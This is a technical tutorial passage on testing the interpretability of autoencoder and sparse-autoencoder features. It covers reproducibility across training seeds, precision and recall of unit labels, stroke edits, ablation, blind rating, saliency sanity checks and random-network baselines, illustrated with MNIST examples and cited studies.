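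The equivalence also depends on an unusual way of presenting the data. With digits as the columns of $X$, each input to the network is one pixel's values across the whole dataset. The network has an encoding weight for every digit, so it can't encode a new one. If the network receives one digit at a time, as usual, it computes $\hat X = DEX$ with nonnegative $D$ and $E$. The restriction then applies to the codes, which have to be nonnegative sums of pixels, and the atoms in $D$ can be strokes. The NNSAE and NCAE also have sigmoid units, so neither is convex NMF.

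Egendal and colleagues compared the methods on cancer genomes, where the parts are mutational signatures, the patterns of mutations that tobacco smoke and other causes leave in DNA. They trained each method on 30 random subsets, each containing 80% of the patients, and compared the signatures across subsets.

| Cancer | Mean cosine between selections, NMF | Mean cosine between selections, autoencoder | Autoencoder's test error relative to NMF's |
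|---|---|---|---|
| Ovary | 0.91 | 0.85 | 1.63 |
| Prostate | 0.86 | 0.88 | 1.23 |
| Uterus | 0.94 | 0.91 | 2.45 |

NMF reconstructed the data better. This is expected on the training patients, because a restricted model can't fit them better than the best unrestricted one. Agreement between selections was similar for both methods. These figures combine the effects of new starting weights and different patients, although any two selections shared about 80% of their patients.

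Cancer researchers also have a catalog of known signatures. NMF's four ovarian signatures were very consistent, at 0.91, but only one matched a signature previously observed in ovarian cancer, and none of the autoencoder's signatures did. Most of the catalog's signatures came from NMF, so it isn't an independent check, and some matches were loose.

### Matching the filters of two runs

Egendal and colleagues measured agreement in a way that works equally well for digit filters. The order of hidden units is arbitrary, so unit 5 in one run may correspond to unit 112 in another. The cosine similarity of two filters,

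$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u\cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|},$$

is 1 if they have the same shape, whatever their scale, and 0 if they have no overlap. The Hungarian algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total similarity. Pairing the most similar filters first can go wrong. Suppose filter A has similarities of 0.9 and 0.8 to the two filters in the other run, and filter B has 0.8 and 0.1. Taking the 0.9 first leaves B with 0.1, for a total of 1.0, while the best pairing has a total of 1.6.

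For two autoencoders trained on MNIST, the procedure is:

1. Train both on the same digits with the same settings, changing only the random seed.
2. Compute the cosine between every atom in the first run and every atom in the second, which gives a 196×196 table for 196 units.
3. Run the Hungarian algorithm on the table. In Python, SciPy's `linear_sum_assignment` does this.
4. Repeat with the encoding filters, leaving out pixels that are always blank, where leftover starting weights would lower the similarity.
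5. Report how many units have the same partner both times with a cosine of at least 0.7, and show the full distribution of similarities.

Unused units should stay in the count. An all-zero filter has no defined cosine and can simply count as unmatched.

Filter size affects the results, so a model with large, blurry filters can look more stable than one with strokes. Two blurred digits that each cover 150 random pixels of a 400-pixel box would have a cosine of about 0.38 by chance, compared with 0.05 for two filters of 20 pixels. If a stroke 2 pixels wide and 10 long moves sideways by one pixel, its cosine with the original is only 0.5, though most people would call it the same stroke. A rough correction is to mirror the second run's filters left to right and match again. The mirrored filters are just as sparse and stroke-like but mostly in the wrong places, so their score gives a baseline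 for each model.

### Do SAEs learn the same features twice?

Most recent work on this question uses SAEs trained on the activations of language models. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs that differed only in their random seed and compared them using the criterion in step 5. Two SAEs with about 32,000 units, trained on the small model Pythia-160M, shared 42% of their features. SAEs with 131,000 units, trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%. Among nine SAEs trained on Pythia-160M, about 35% of the features in a typical one appeared in none of the other eight. Some of these unshared features had clear, accurate descriptions, so a feature can be easy to interpret without being reproducible.

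Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on the language model GPT-2. On average, a feature had a close match in about 75% of the other runs. This is a looser standard, because it compares only atoms and lets several features share a match. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of runs and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. The results depended on the type of SAE, shown here at similar levels of sparsity:

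| SAE | Variance explained | Stable | Unstable |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU with an L1 penalty | 83.3% | 81.0% | 0.3% |
| JumpReLU | 88.4% | 62.0% | 3.4% |
| TopK | 89.2% | 52.2% | 9.8% |

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025) are more optimistic in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Should Prioritize Feature Consistency in SAEs*. They report a mean matched cosine of 0.80 for TopK SAEs on Pythia-160M and found TopK more consistent than the standard ReLU design, whereas the other two studies found the reverse. They chose the settings that gave the most agreement for each design and averaged over all units, including rarely active ones, which were more common in the standard SAE. A mean of 0.80 can also include many poor matches, and the average for the rarest group of features was 0.51.

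More training data helps, but features need more of it to stabilize than reconstruction does. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compares SAEs trained on 5 to 50 million activation vectors with a reference trained on 500 million. Reconstruction was already close to the reference at the low end of that range. Across the range, the share of strictly matched features rose from 2.2% to 28.9% for BatchTopK and from 28.4% to 47.3% for ReLU. Two of the three matched pairs printed in the paper have the same unit number in both SAEs, which suggests that the networks started from the same weights, so agreement between different seeds could be lower. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues also prove that, with enough data and successful training, two SAEs will converge on the same features if the best solution is unique. If it isn't, as in the two-pixel example,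 more data of the same kind won't remove the ambiguity.

We can't predict from these percentages how a 196-unit autoencoder will behave on MNIST, so the only way to know is to train the network again. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap in smaller SAEs, which is encouraging, but Jedryszek and Crook's MNIST networks shared under 2% of their features when trained without a weight penalty.

### What agreement between runs can establish

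A stroke that appears in only one run may well be an accident of the starting weights, but that explanation is very unlikely for a stroke that appears in nearly every run. Gerasimov and colleagues show that comparing runs can catch errors that other checks miss. They trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Automatically generated descriptions of the features could still score well, but the share of features that were stable across runs fell sharply.

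A real part can still fail the check. In one of Song and colleagues' artificial datasets, SAEs with twice as many units as there were true features learned features that matched the true ones with a mean cosine of 0.95. Features from different runs matched each other at only 0.77, because the runs used different spare units for the same feature. Gerasimov and colleagues built a dataset with 80 ordinary features and 20 confined to a single plane. The ordinary features reappeared in nearly every run, but the confined ones reappeared in only about a quarter, although the SAEs did find the plane. In a digit autoencoder, several strokes that cover the same curve could fail in this way, because each run could cut the curve at different points.

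A part that appears in two training runs is not necessarily a part of the data. Principal component analysis gives the same components of MNIST every time, apart from their signs, but people don't generally take them for the strokes that writers drew. Two runs of an autoencoder have the same penalties, architecture and number of units, and those choices can produce the same parts in both. It would be stronger evidence if the same strokes appeared under a different penalty or with twice as many units.

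A control dataset would also help. One can make it by shuffling each pixel's values independently across the 60,000 training digits. This keeps the average amount of ink at every pixel but destroys the strokes. If a model's filters are about as stable on the shuffled images as on the real ones, their stability isn't evidence of strokes.

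## Testing what a unit responds to and does

A stroke-shaped filter doesn't show whether its unit responds to that stroke in real digits, or whether the network uses the unit to draw it, even if the filter reappears in every training run and doesn't appear when the training images are shuffled. Testing either requires running digits through the network. It matters that the unit is labeled before this test, because someone who has already seen the activations can easily write a label that fits them.

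1. Write down, from the filters alone, what the unit should respond to.
2. Look at digits from the whole range of the unit's activation.
3. Score the label on held-out digits.
4. Erase the stroke from digits that have it, add it to digits that don't, and record the activation each time.
5. Set the unit's activation to zero and map the change in the reconstruction.

### The label comes first

A label is only useful if it could turn out to be wrong, and "stroke detector" fits almost any result. A label like "a roughly horizontal bar, at least six pixels long, in the top third of the digit" is specific enough that two people could use it to sort digits and mostly agree. If a unit has separate encoding and decoding weights, each filter needs its own label, because the encoding label predicts what activates the unit and the decoding label predicts what the unit draws. The written record should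 also include the activation threshold that counts as firing, which can be chosen on the training digits.

The usual next step is to look at the images that activate the unit most. *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders* (Sharma, 2026) did this with the 50 image patches that most activated each unit of an SAE trained on an aircraft classifier's activations. Even these were often mixed. One unit's patches mostly showed the fairings under the wings, but some came from other parts of the fuselage. Another unit responded to rear landing gear and sometimes to engines, and only on Boeing 737s.

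Weaker activations are likely to be even more mixed. For SAEs trained on CLIP, an image model, Korznikov and colleagues showed images at the 100th, 75th, 50th and 25th percentiles of each unit's activation, next to the same display for SAEs with random weights. In two of the four layers they examined, some trained units clearly picked out a single concept. Many units in the other two layers were ambiguous, and the trained and random displays weren't always easy to tell apart.

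The same display works for a digit autoencoder, with perhaps ten images from around each percentile. It helps to add ten images that fit the unit's label but don't activate it, because a display sorted by activation tends to leave these out.

### Precision and recall

In an invented example, someone labels a unit "bar across the top" and runs the 10,000 MNIST test digits through the network. Of these digits, 1,500 have such a bar. The unit fires on 600 digits, and 420 of those have the bar, so it misses the other 1,080 digits that have one.

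$$\text{precision} = \frac{420}{600} = 0.70, \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{420}{1500} = 0.28.$$

Precision is the share of images activating the unit that fit the label, and recall is the share of images fitting the label that activate the unit. The unit stays off for 72% of the digits with a bar, and 30% of the digits that activate it have no bar. The 20 digits with the highest activation might still all have a perfect bar, so anyone who saw only those would think the label was flawless. A display of the top 20 measures precision at a very high threshold. If only those 20 counted as activating the unit, precision would be 1.00 and recall about 0.01.

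Since 15% of the digits have the bar, a unit that fired at random would have a precision of about 0.15, so the measured 0.70 is good evidence that the unit's activity is related to the bar. Plain accuracy would be a poor measure because the unit is off for 94% of the digits. A label that fitted no digits would therefore agree with the unit 94% of the time, more than the 87% for the bar label.

Two common scores combine precision and recall. F1 is twice the overlap divided by the sum of the two counts, or $840/2100 = 0.40$. Intersection over union (IoU) is the overlap divided by the number of digits that fit the label, activate the unit, or both, which is $420/1680 = 0.25$.

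Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, tested 18 such measures by making correct labels worse, either removing the label from half of the images that had it or adding it to images that shouldn't have it. A reliable score should fall both times. Only five measures passed: F1, IoU, Pearson correlation, cosine similarity, and the area under the precision–recall curve. (They treat the label as a prediction of the unit's activity, so their "recall" is precision here, and the reverse.) Doing the same to the invented label gives roughly these scores:

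| Label | Precision | Recall | F1 | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 1,500 digits | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Half of them removed at random | 0.35 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.18 |
| 1,500 other digits added at random | 0.75 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.14 |

Precision goes up when the label becomes too broad, and recall doesn't change when half of the digits are removed from the label. Oikarinen and colleagues use a unit that responds to pets to explain the first problem. If raters see only the images that activate the unit, "animal" scores as well as "pet", because those images all show animals.

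The label should also be compared with simpler ones. MNIST comes with digit classes, so "is a 7" can be scored without extra labelling. Suppose 450 of the 600 digits that make the unit fire are 7s. The test set has 1,028 7s, so "is a 7" has a precision of 0.75, a recall of 0.44 and an F1 of 0.55. The class would then describe the unit better than the bar does, even though the filter looks like a bar.

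Nobody has labeled the bars in MNIST, but checking a sample is enough to estimate recall. One could check all 600 digits that activate the unit and a random 400 of the other 9,400. About 46 of the 400 should have a bar, which scales up to about 1,080 of the 9,400. Allowing for sampling error, recall would be between 0.23 and 0.35. The person checking the digits shouldn't know which ones activated the unit.

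A label can be right even when its recall is low. If several units have nearly the same atom, shifted by a pixel or two, each may respond to a different share of the bars. If so, scoring the group as one detector that fires whenever any of its units does should raise recall sharply without much loss of precision.

### Erasing and adding the stroke

Precision and recall can't show whether the unit responds to the bar or to something that usually appears with it. If the unit fires on 7s, the cause could be the bar, the diagonal, or both, and editing the digits can show which.

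With a single encoding layer, the effect of an edit on the unit's weighted sum is simple arithmetic:

$$\Delta z_j = \sum_i w_{ji}\,\Delta x_i.$$

Erasing a bar of 20 fully inked pixels with an average weight of 0.3 lowers the sum by 6, whatever the rest of the digit looks like. The effect on the activation does depend on the rest of the digit, and on the bias. With a bias of −4, three digits that all contain the bar could behave quite differently:

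| Contribution of the digit's other ink | Activation with the bar | Activation with the bar erased |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | 0.95 | 0.05 |
| +5 | 0.999 | 0.73 |
| −5 | 0.05 | 0.0001 |

The bar decides whether the unit is on only in the first digit. In the second, the other ink is enough to turn it on, and in the third, the other ink keeps it off despite the bar. The bar alone on a blank image gives a sum of 2 and an activation of 0.88, so it is enough to turn the unit on when there is no other ink. The filter looks the same in all three cases, and the edits measure how often each case occurs among real digits.

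An edit needs a control, because removing ink anywhere may change the activation. Sharma blurred the patch that had activated a unit and, for comparison, a random patch in the same photograph. For digits, one can erase the same amount of ink elsewhere, or add the same bar lower down. Shifting an added bar by one or two pixels shows how sensitive the activation is to the bar's position.

Erasing part of a digit is less artificial on MNIST than in a photograph, because the background is normally blank, but it can still create shapes that nobody writes. A 7 without its top bar looks like a slanted 1, which is a normal shape. An 8 with a gap in its upper loop is stranger, and a unit's response to it may be a poor guide to how the unit responds to ordinary digits. Where possible, it's better to use natural variation, such as 7s written with and without a crossbar. If a stroke is added, its pixel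 values should not exceed full ink, as in scans.

### Taking the unit out

Ablation tests whether the unit also draws the stroke. In an autoencoder with one hidden layer, setting $h_j$ to zero does not change the other activations, because they depend only on the input. If the output is linear, ablation therefore removes exactly $h_j w_j$ from the reconstruction, which is the atom scaled by the activation.

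So the ablation map of a linear decoder can't reveal a shape that the atom didn't already show. It does show how much the unit matters for a particular digit. Let $r = x - \hat x$ be the part of the digit that the full network fails to reconstruct. Removing the unit changes the error by

$$\tfrac12\|r + h_j w_j\|^2 - \tfrac12\|r\|^2 = h_j\, r\cdot w_j + \tfrac12 h_j^2\|w_j\|^2.$$

If the reconstruction is good, $r$ is small and the last term dominates. An atom with a weight of 0.5 on each of 20 pixels, at an activation of 0.8, makes that term 1.6. For comparison, Hosseini-Asl and colleagues' NCAE had an average error of 1.88 per digit. If the total is negative, the unit was making the reconstruction worse.

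One can test the label by averaging the ablation maps separately over digits with the bar and digits without it. If the unit draws the bar, ablating it should remove much more ink from the first group, mostly where the bars are. Ablating a random unit with a similar activation is a control. Sharma used random units this way and added a second baseline that passed activations through the SAE without suppressing anything. An SAE inside a larger network needs this second baseline because the SAE's reconstruction errors also affect the network's output. In a digit autoencoder, the ordinary reconstruction serves as this baseline.

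Ablating a unit may have little effect only because other units have nearly the same atom. Ablating it together with the units whose atoms are most similar would test this.

NMF and the MP-SAE search for a code instead of computing it in one pass, so one can ablate a unit in two ways. Deleting the unit and keeping all other activations as they were measures what it contributed to this reconstruction. One can also search again after deleting it, which measures how replaceable the unit is. The loss may then be much smaller, because similar atoms can compensate for the missing one.

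### Splitting a reconstruction into contributions

Instead of removing one unit, one can divide a whole reconstruction among all of them. With a linear output,

$$\hat x = b_2 + \sum_j h_j w_j,$$

so the maps $h_j w_j$ and the offset add up to the reconstruction exactly, pixel by pixel. This holds for negative weights too. Clipping the output to the range from 0 to 1 afterwards breaks the equality wherever it changes a pixel.

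Ayinde and Zurada's 2017 overview shows a sum of this kind, with a 6 built from four scaled decoding filters. The figure's approximate-equality sign includes three sources of error: the network's reconstruction error, the omitted contributions of the other 192 units, and the omitted biases. Ayinde and Zurada also rescaled the weights for display, so a reader can't check the result by adding up the printed pictures.

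A complete version would need only two more pictures after the four largest contributions, one of the other 192 units' contributions combined and one of the offset. The six pictures, drawn on one gray scale, would add up to the reconstruction, and the fifth would show how much the "four parts" account leaves out. The ranking should use the size of the contribution, $h_j\|w_j\|$, because a unit with a high activation and a faint atom contributes little.

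With a sigmoid output, the sum of the offset and the units' contributions is exact only before the sigmoid. For example, if a pixel has an offset of −6 and three units each add 4, the sum before the sigmoid is 6.

| Units included | Sum | Pixel value |
|---|---|---|
| None | −6 | 0.002 |
| One | −2 | 0.12 |
| Two | 2 | 0.88 |
| Three | 6 | 0.998 |

Ablating any one of the three units lowers the pixel's value by 0.12. These losses add up to 0.35, although the units together raise the value by 0.995. Adding the units one at a time raises it by 0.12, then 0.76, then 0.12, even though the units are identical. Averaging over all orders would give each unit a fair share of 0.33, but this average is a convention for dividing credit, not something the network computes.

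For the original SAE and NCAE, which have sigmoid outputs, it's therefore best to draw contribution maps and the offset before the sigmoid, where the sum $-6+4+4+4=6$ holds exactly. Ablation maps drawn after the sigmoid are still useful because they show the visible change, but they shouldn't be added together. They can also look quite unlike the atom, since a pixel that several units push far above zero barely changes when one of them is removed.

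### Rating filters blind

Some claims are about how filters look, for example that one model's filters look more like strokes than another's. These claims are worth testing with raters who didn't train the models. The raters should see individual filters in random order, all on the same gray scale and without model names. Dark pixels could still reveal that a filter comes from an SAE, so a second round showing only the absolute values of the weights may help.

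The set should also include filters that can't be meaningful. Filters from an untrained network are the easiest to reject. Trained filters with their pixels shuffled are more useful, because they keep their weights, and so their Hoyer sparseness, but lose any connected shape. Filters from a network trained on the control images, made by shuffling each pixel's values across digits, are harder still to reject, because they come from real training on images with the same average ink at each pixel. If raters call a third of these "strokes", a rate of 50% for the new model is less impressive.

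Suppose a rater sees 40 pairs of filters, each with one from a network trained on digits and one from a network trained on the control images, and must pick the one trained on digits. Getting 27 right gives a one-sided p-value of about 0.02, so a rater who guessed would do at least this well about one time in fifty. The true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 52% to 80%. This would be decent evidence that the digit-trained filters have a visible property that the controls lack, though that property might be something other than showing parts of digits.

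Statisticians have developed a similar test for plots, called the lineup protocol. In *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests*, Li, Cook and colleagues (2023) hide the plot of the real data among 19 plots of simulated data and ask observers who haven't seen it to pick the one that differs most. If the real plot doesn't differ systematically from the others, an observer picks it with probability 1/20. They recommend this test because people nearly always see some pattern in a single plot.

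The developers of the L1/L2-NCSAE say that its filters are sparser and more localized than the NCAE's. A lineup could settle whether observers can see the difference. They would look for a grid of L1/L2-NCSAE filters among 19 grids from NCAEs trained with different seeds. If they can't find it, the visible difference between the models is no larger than the difference between two runs of the NCAE.

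Several raters are better than one, but their answers aren't independent when they all judge the same pictures. In an example from *Model Choice and Diagnostics for Linear Mixed-Effects Models* (2015), 11 of 73 observers picked the real plot from a lineup, and the reported p-value is 0.0171. If 73 people had guessed independently among 20 panels, the p-value would be about 0.001. The reported value is probably larger because it accounts for everyone seeing the same panels, one of which might stand out by chance.

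Agreement between raters needs a correction for chance. If two raters each call 80% of the filters strokes, they would agree on $0.8^2 + 0.2^2 = 68\%$ of them even if they judged at random, so an observed agreement of 75% is only a little better than chance. Cohen's kappa, the usual corrected measure, is $(0.75-0.68)/(1-0.68)$, or about 0.22, where 1 is perfect agreement. A kappa that low would suggest that "looks like a stroke" is too vague to rank models by.

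### Saliency maps that ignored the network

Controls of this kind became common in interpretability research after several popular methods produced convincing pictures that had little to do with the network. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) studied methods that highlight the pixels behind a classifier's decision in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In one test, they replaced the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer. In a second test, they trained networks on randomly assigned labels. A map that explains what the network learned should change a great deal in both tests. Simple gradient maps did change, but the cleaner-looking maps from guided backpropagation stayed almost the same when the weights became random.

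In tests on MNIST, several saliency methods that roughly multiply each pixel by the gradient at that pixel still produced maps showing a recognizable digit when the network had learned random labels. The background of an MNIST image is zero, so the product is zero there whatever the weights are, and the map takes the shape of the digit.

Adebayo and colleagues also consider a linear model. Its gradient is just its weights, so a picture of the gradient becomes white noise when the weights are random, and the method passes their randomization test. An encoding filter passes for the same reason. In a one-layer model, a picture of the filter shows the weights the network uses, so unlike a guided-backpropagation map, it can't be independent of the network.

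The warning does apply to maps of $w_{ji}x_i$, which show how much each pixel of a digit contributed to a unit's sum. These maps look like pieces of the digit whatever the weights are, so they should appear next to the same maps for random weights. An autoencoder trains without labels, so the random-label test has no direct counterpart, but training on the control images serves a similar purpose.

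Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of images affected the outcome of these tests. An MNIST image contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network might both correctly highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map was known, for example by adding a rectangle or a circle to a digit and training one network to identify the shape and another the digit. On these tasks, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object for each network and gave a visibly different map for a random network. They conclude that the checks are still reasonable but may be too weak to choose between methods. For a digit autoencoder, this suggests adding a stray mark away from the digit. If the maps for a "bar" unit also highlight the mark, they partly just show where the ink is.

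### Optimized images that don't match normal behavior

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *Don't trust your eyes*, examined feature visualizations, which are images optimized to excite one unit as much as possible. They gave an image classifier a small extra circuit that detects whether the input is a photograph or an optimized image and routes the two differently. This let them make a unit's visualization show anything, including the Mona Lisa, while the classifier's accuracy on photographs fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

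They also tested a classifier that nobody had tampered with. In the first two thirds of its layers, photographs of a class produced activations that differed about as much from those for the class's visualization as from those for photographs of other classes. The match with the visualization improved only in the later layers.

Their theoretical argument applies even to very simple units. Knowing which inputs give a unit's highest and lowest outputs doesn't determine its output elsewhere, even if the unit is linear with more than one input. Two units with two pixels each are enough to see why:

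| Weights | Highest output | Lowest output | Output for (1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.05) | 0.95, at (1, 1) | 0, at (0, 0) | 0.9 |
| (0.05, 0.9) | 0.95, at (1, 1) | 0, at (0, 0) | 0.05 |

The optimized images are identical, but the units respond in opposite ways to an image with ink only in the first pixel. The difference is easy to see in their filters. This is an advantage of small models, since a unit's filter and bias together determine its exact response to every image. The hidden circuit isn't possible here either, because it needs several layers.

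Geirhos and colleagues made 512 units in a classifier show nearly the same visualization by adding weights that have no effect on normal images. A related trick would work on a digit autoencoder. Someone could draw any picture on the always-blank pixels of an encoding filter, or add any pattern orthogonal to the digits, without changing how the network handles MNIST. Noise left over from the initial weights can also alter a filter's appearance without affecting how the network handles digits. An encoding filter therefore describes the unit's computation exactly but can be a poor guide to what the unit does with digits, so the activations have to come from real digits.

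### Labels and scores that random networks can earn

Researchers who study large networks often have a language model write and score the labels. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the activations of language models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. Some of these models had been trained normally and others had random weights. A language model described 100 features from each SAE, and the score measured how well those descriptions predicted where each feature was active. In many settings, features from the random models scored about as well as features from the trained ones. A control that gave the model fresh noise in place of each word scored near chance.

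Features from random networks tended to respond to one or a few specific words, while those from the later layers of trained networks were less tied to particular words. Heap and colleagues suggest that text is already sparse and structured, and that a random network preserves much of this structure or even increases it. If so, descriptions of the features can be accurate without describing anything the network learned.

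The filters of an untrained digit autoencoder are easy to recognize because they look like static. Its units could still match labels fairly well, since a 0 and a 1 have ink in such different places that a unit with random weights will fire more on some classes than on others. The invented unit's F1 of 0.40 should therefore be compared with scores from an untrained network, after setting each bias so that the unit fires on 6% of digits and finding the best label for each unit in the same way. If random units often reach 0.35, then 0.40 is very weak evidence that training made a difference. The difference may be clearer in small models, because Heap and colleagues found a larger gap between trained and random networks for their smallest models, and note that the two were easy to distinguish in an earlier study of one-layer language models.

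Korznikov and colleagues made the SAE partly random while leaving the language model intact. They froze either the decoder or the encoder at random values, or let each atom move only while its cosine similarity to its random starting direction stayed at 0.8 or more ("soft-frozen"). Probing measures how well a single unit predicts a concept, and editing measures whether changing units can alter one fact without altering others. These are their results for one SAE design on a layer of Gemma 2 2B.

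| SAE | Variance explained | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

Automated label scores were also close, at 0.90 for the fully trained SAE and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one. But in Korznikov and colleagues' own significance tests, the fully trained SAE was better at reconstruction in all 30 comparisons, at probing in 21 and at editing in 20. Their claim that the baselines match trained SAEs is therefore somewhat too strong.

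The soft-frozen decoder, which comes closest overall, is also far from random. An atom with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting direction can have a similarity of up to 0.6 to a direction at right angles to that starting direction. Two random directions in this 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so training could move these atoms a long way toward meaningful directions. The fully frozen versions are a better test of how well random weights can perform. They did noticeably worse on most measures, but still well enough to show that a good probing score is weak evidence by itself.

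Any trained autoencoder should reconstruct MNIST digits far better than the frozen decoder does. The language-model SAEs had 73,728 atoms in 2,304 dimensions, so some random atom was likely to be useful for almost anything. On MNIST, 196 random atoms span only a quarter of the 784 dimensions, so even the best possible activations would capture only about a quarter of the variation around the offset image.

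A network with a frozen random encoder and a trained decoder would be a harder baseline. Most of the variation in MNIST lies along far fewer than 196 directions, so 196 random filters probably preserve most of the information in a digit. The decoder could recover much of that information, so the network might reconstruct digits fairly well even though its encoding filters are random noise. Running the label scores, stroke edits and ablations on this network would take little extra work and would show which of those results depend on training the encoder.
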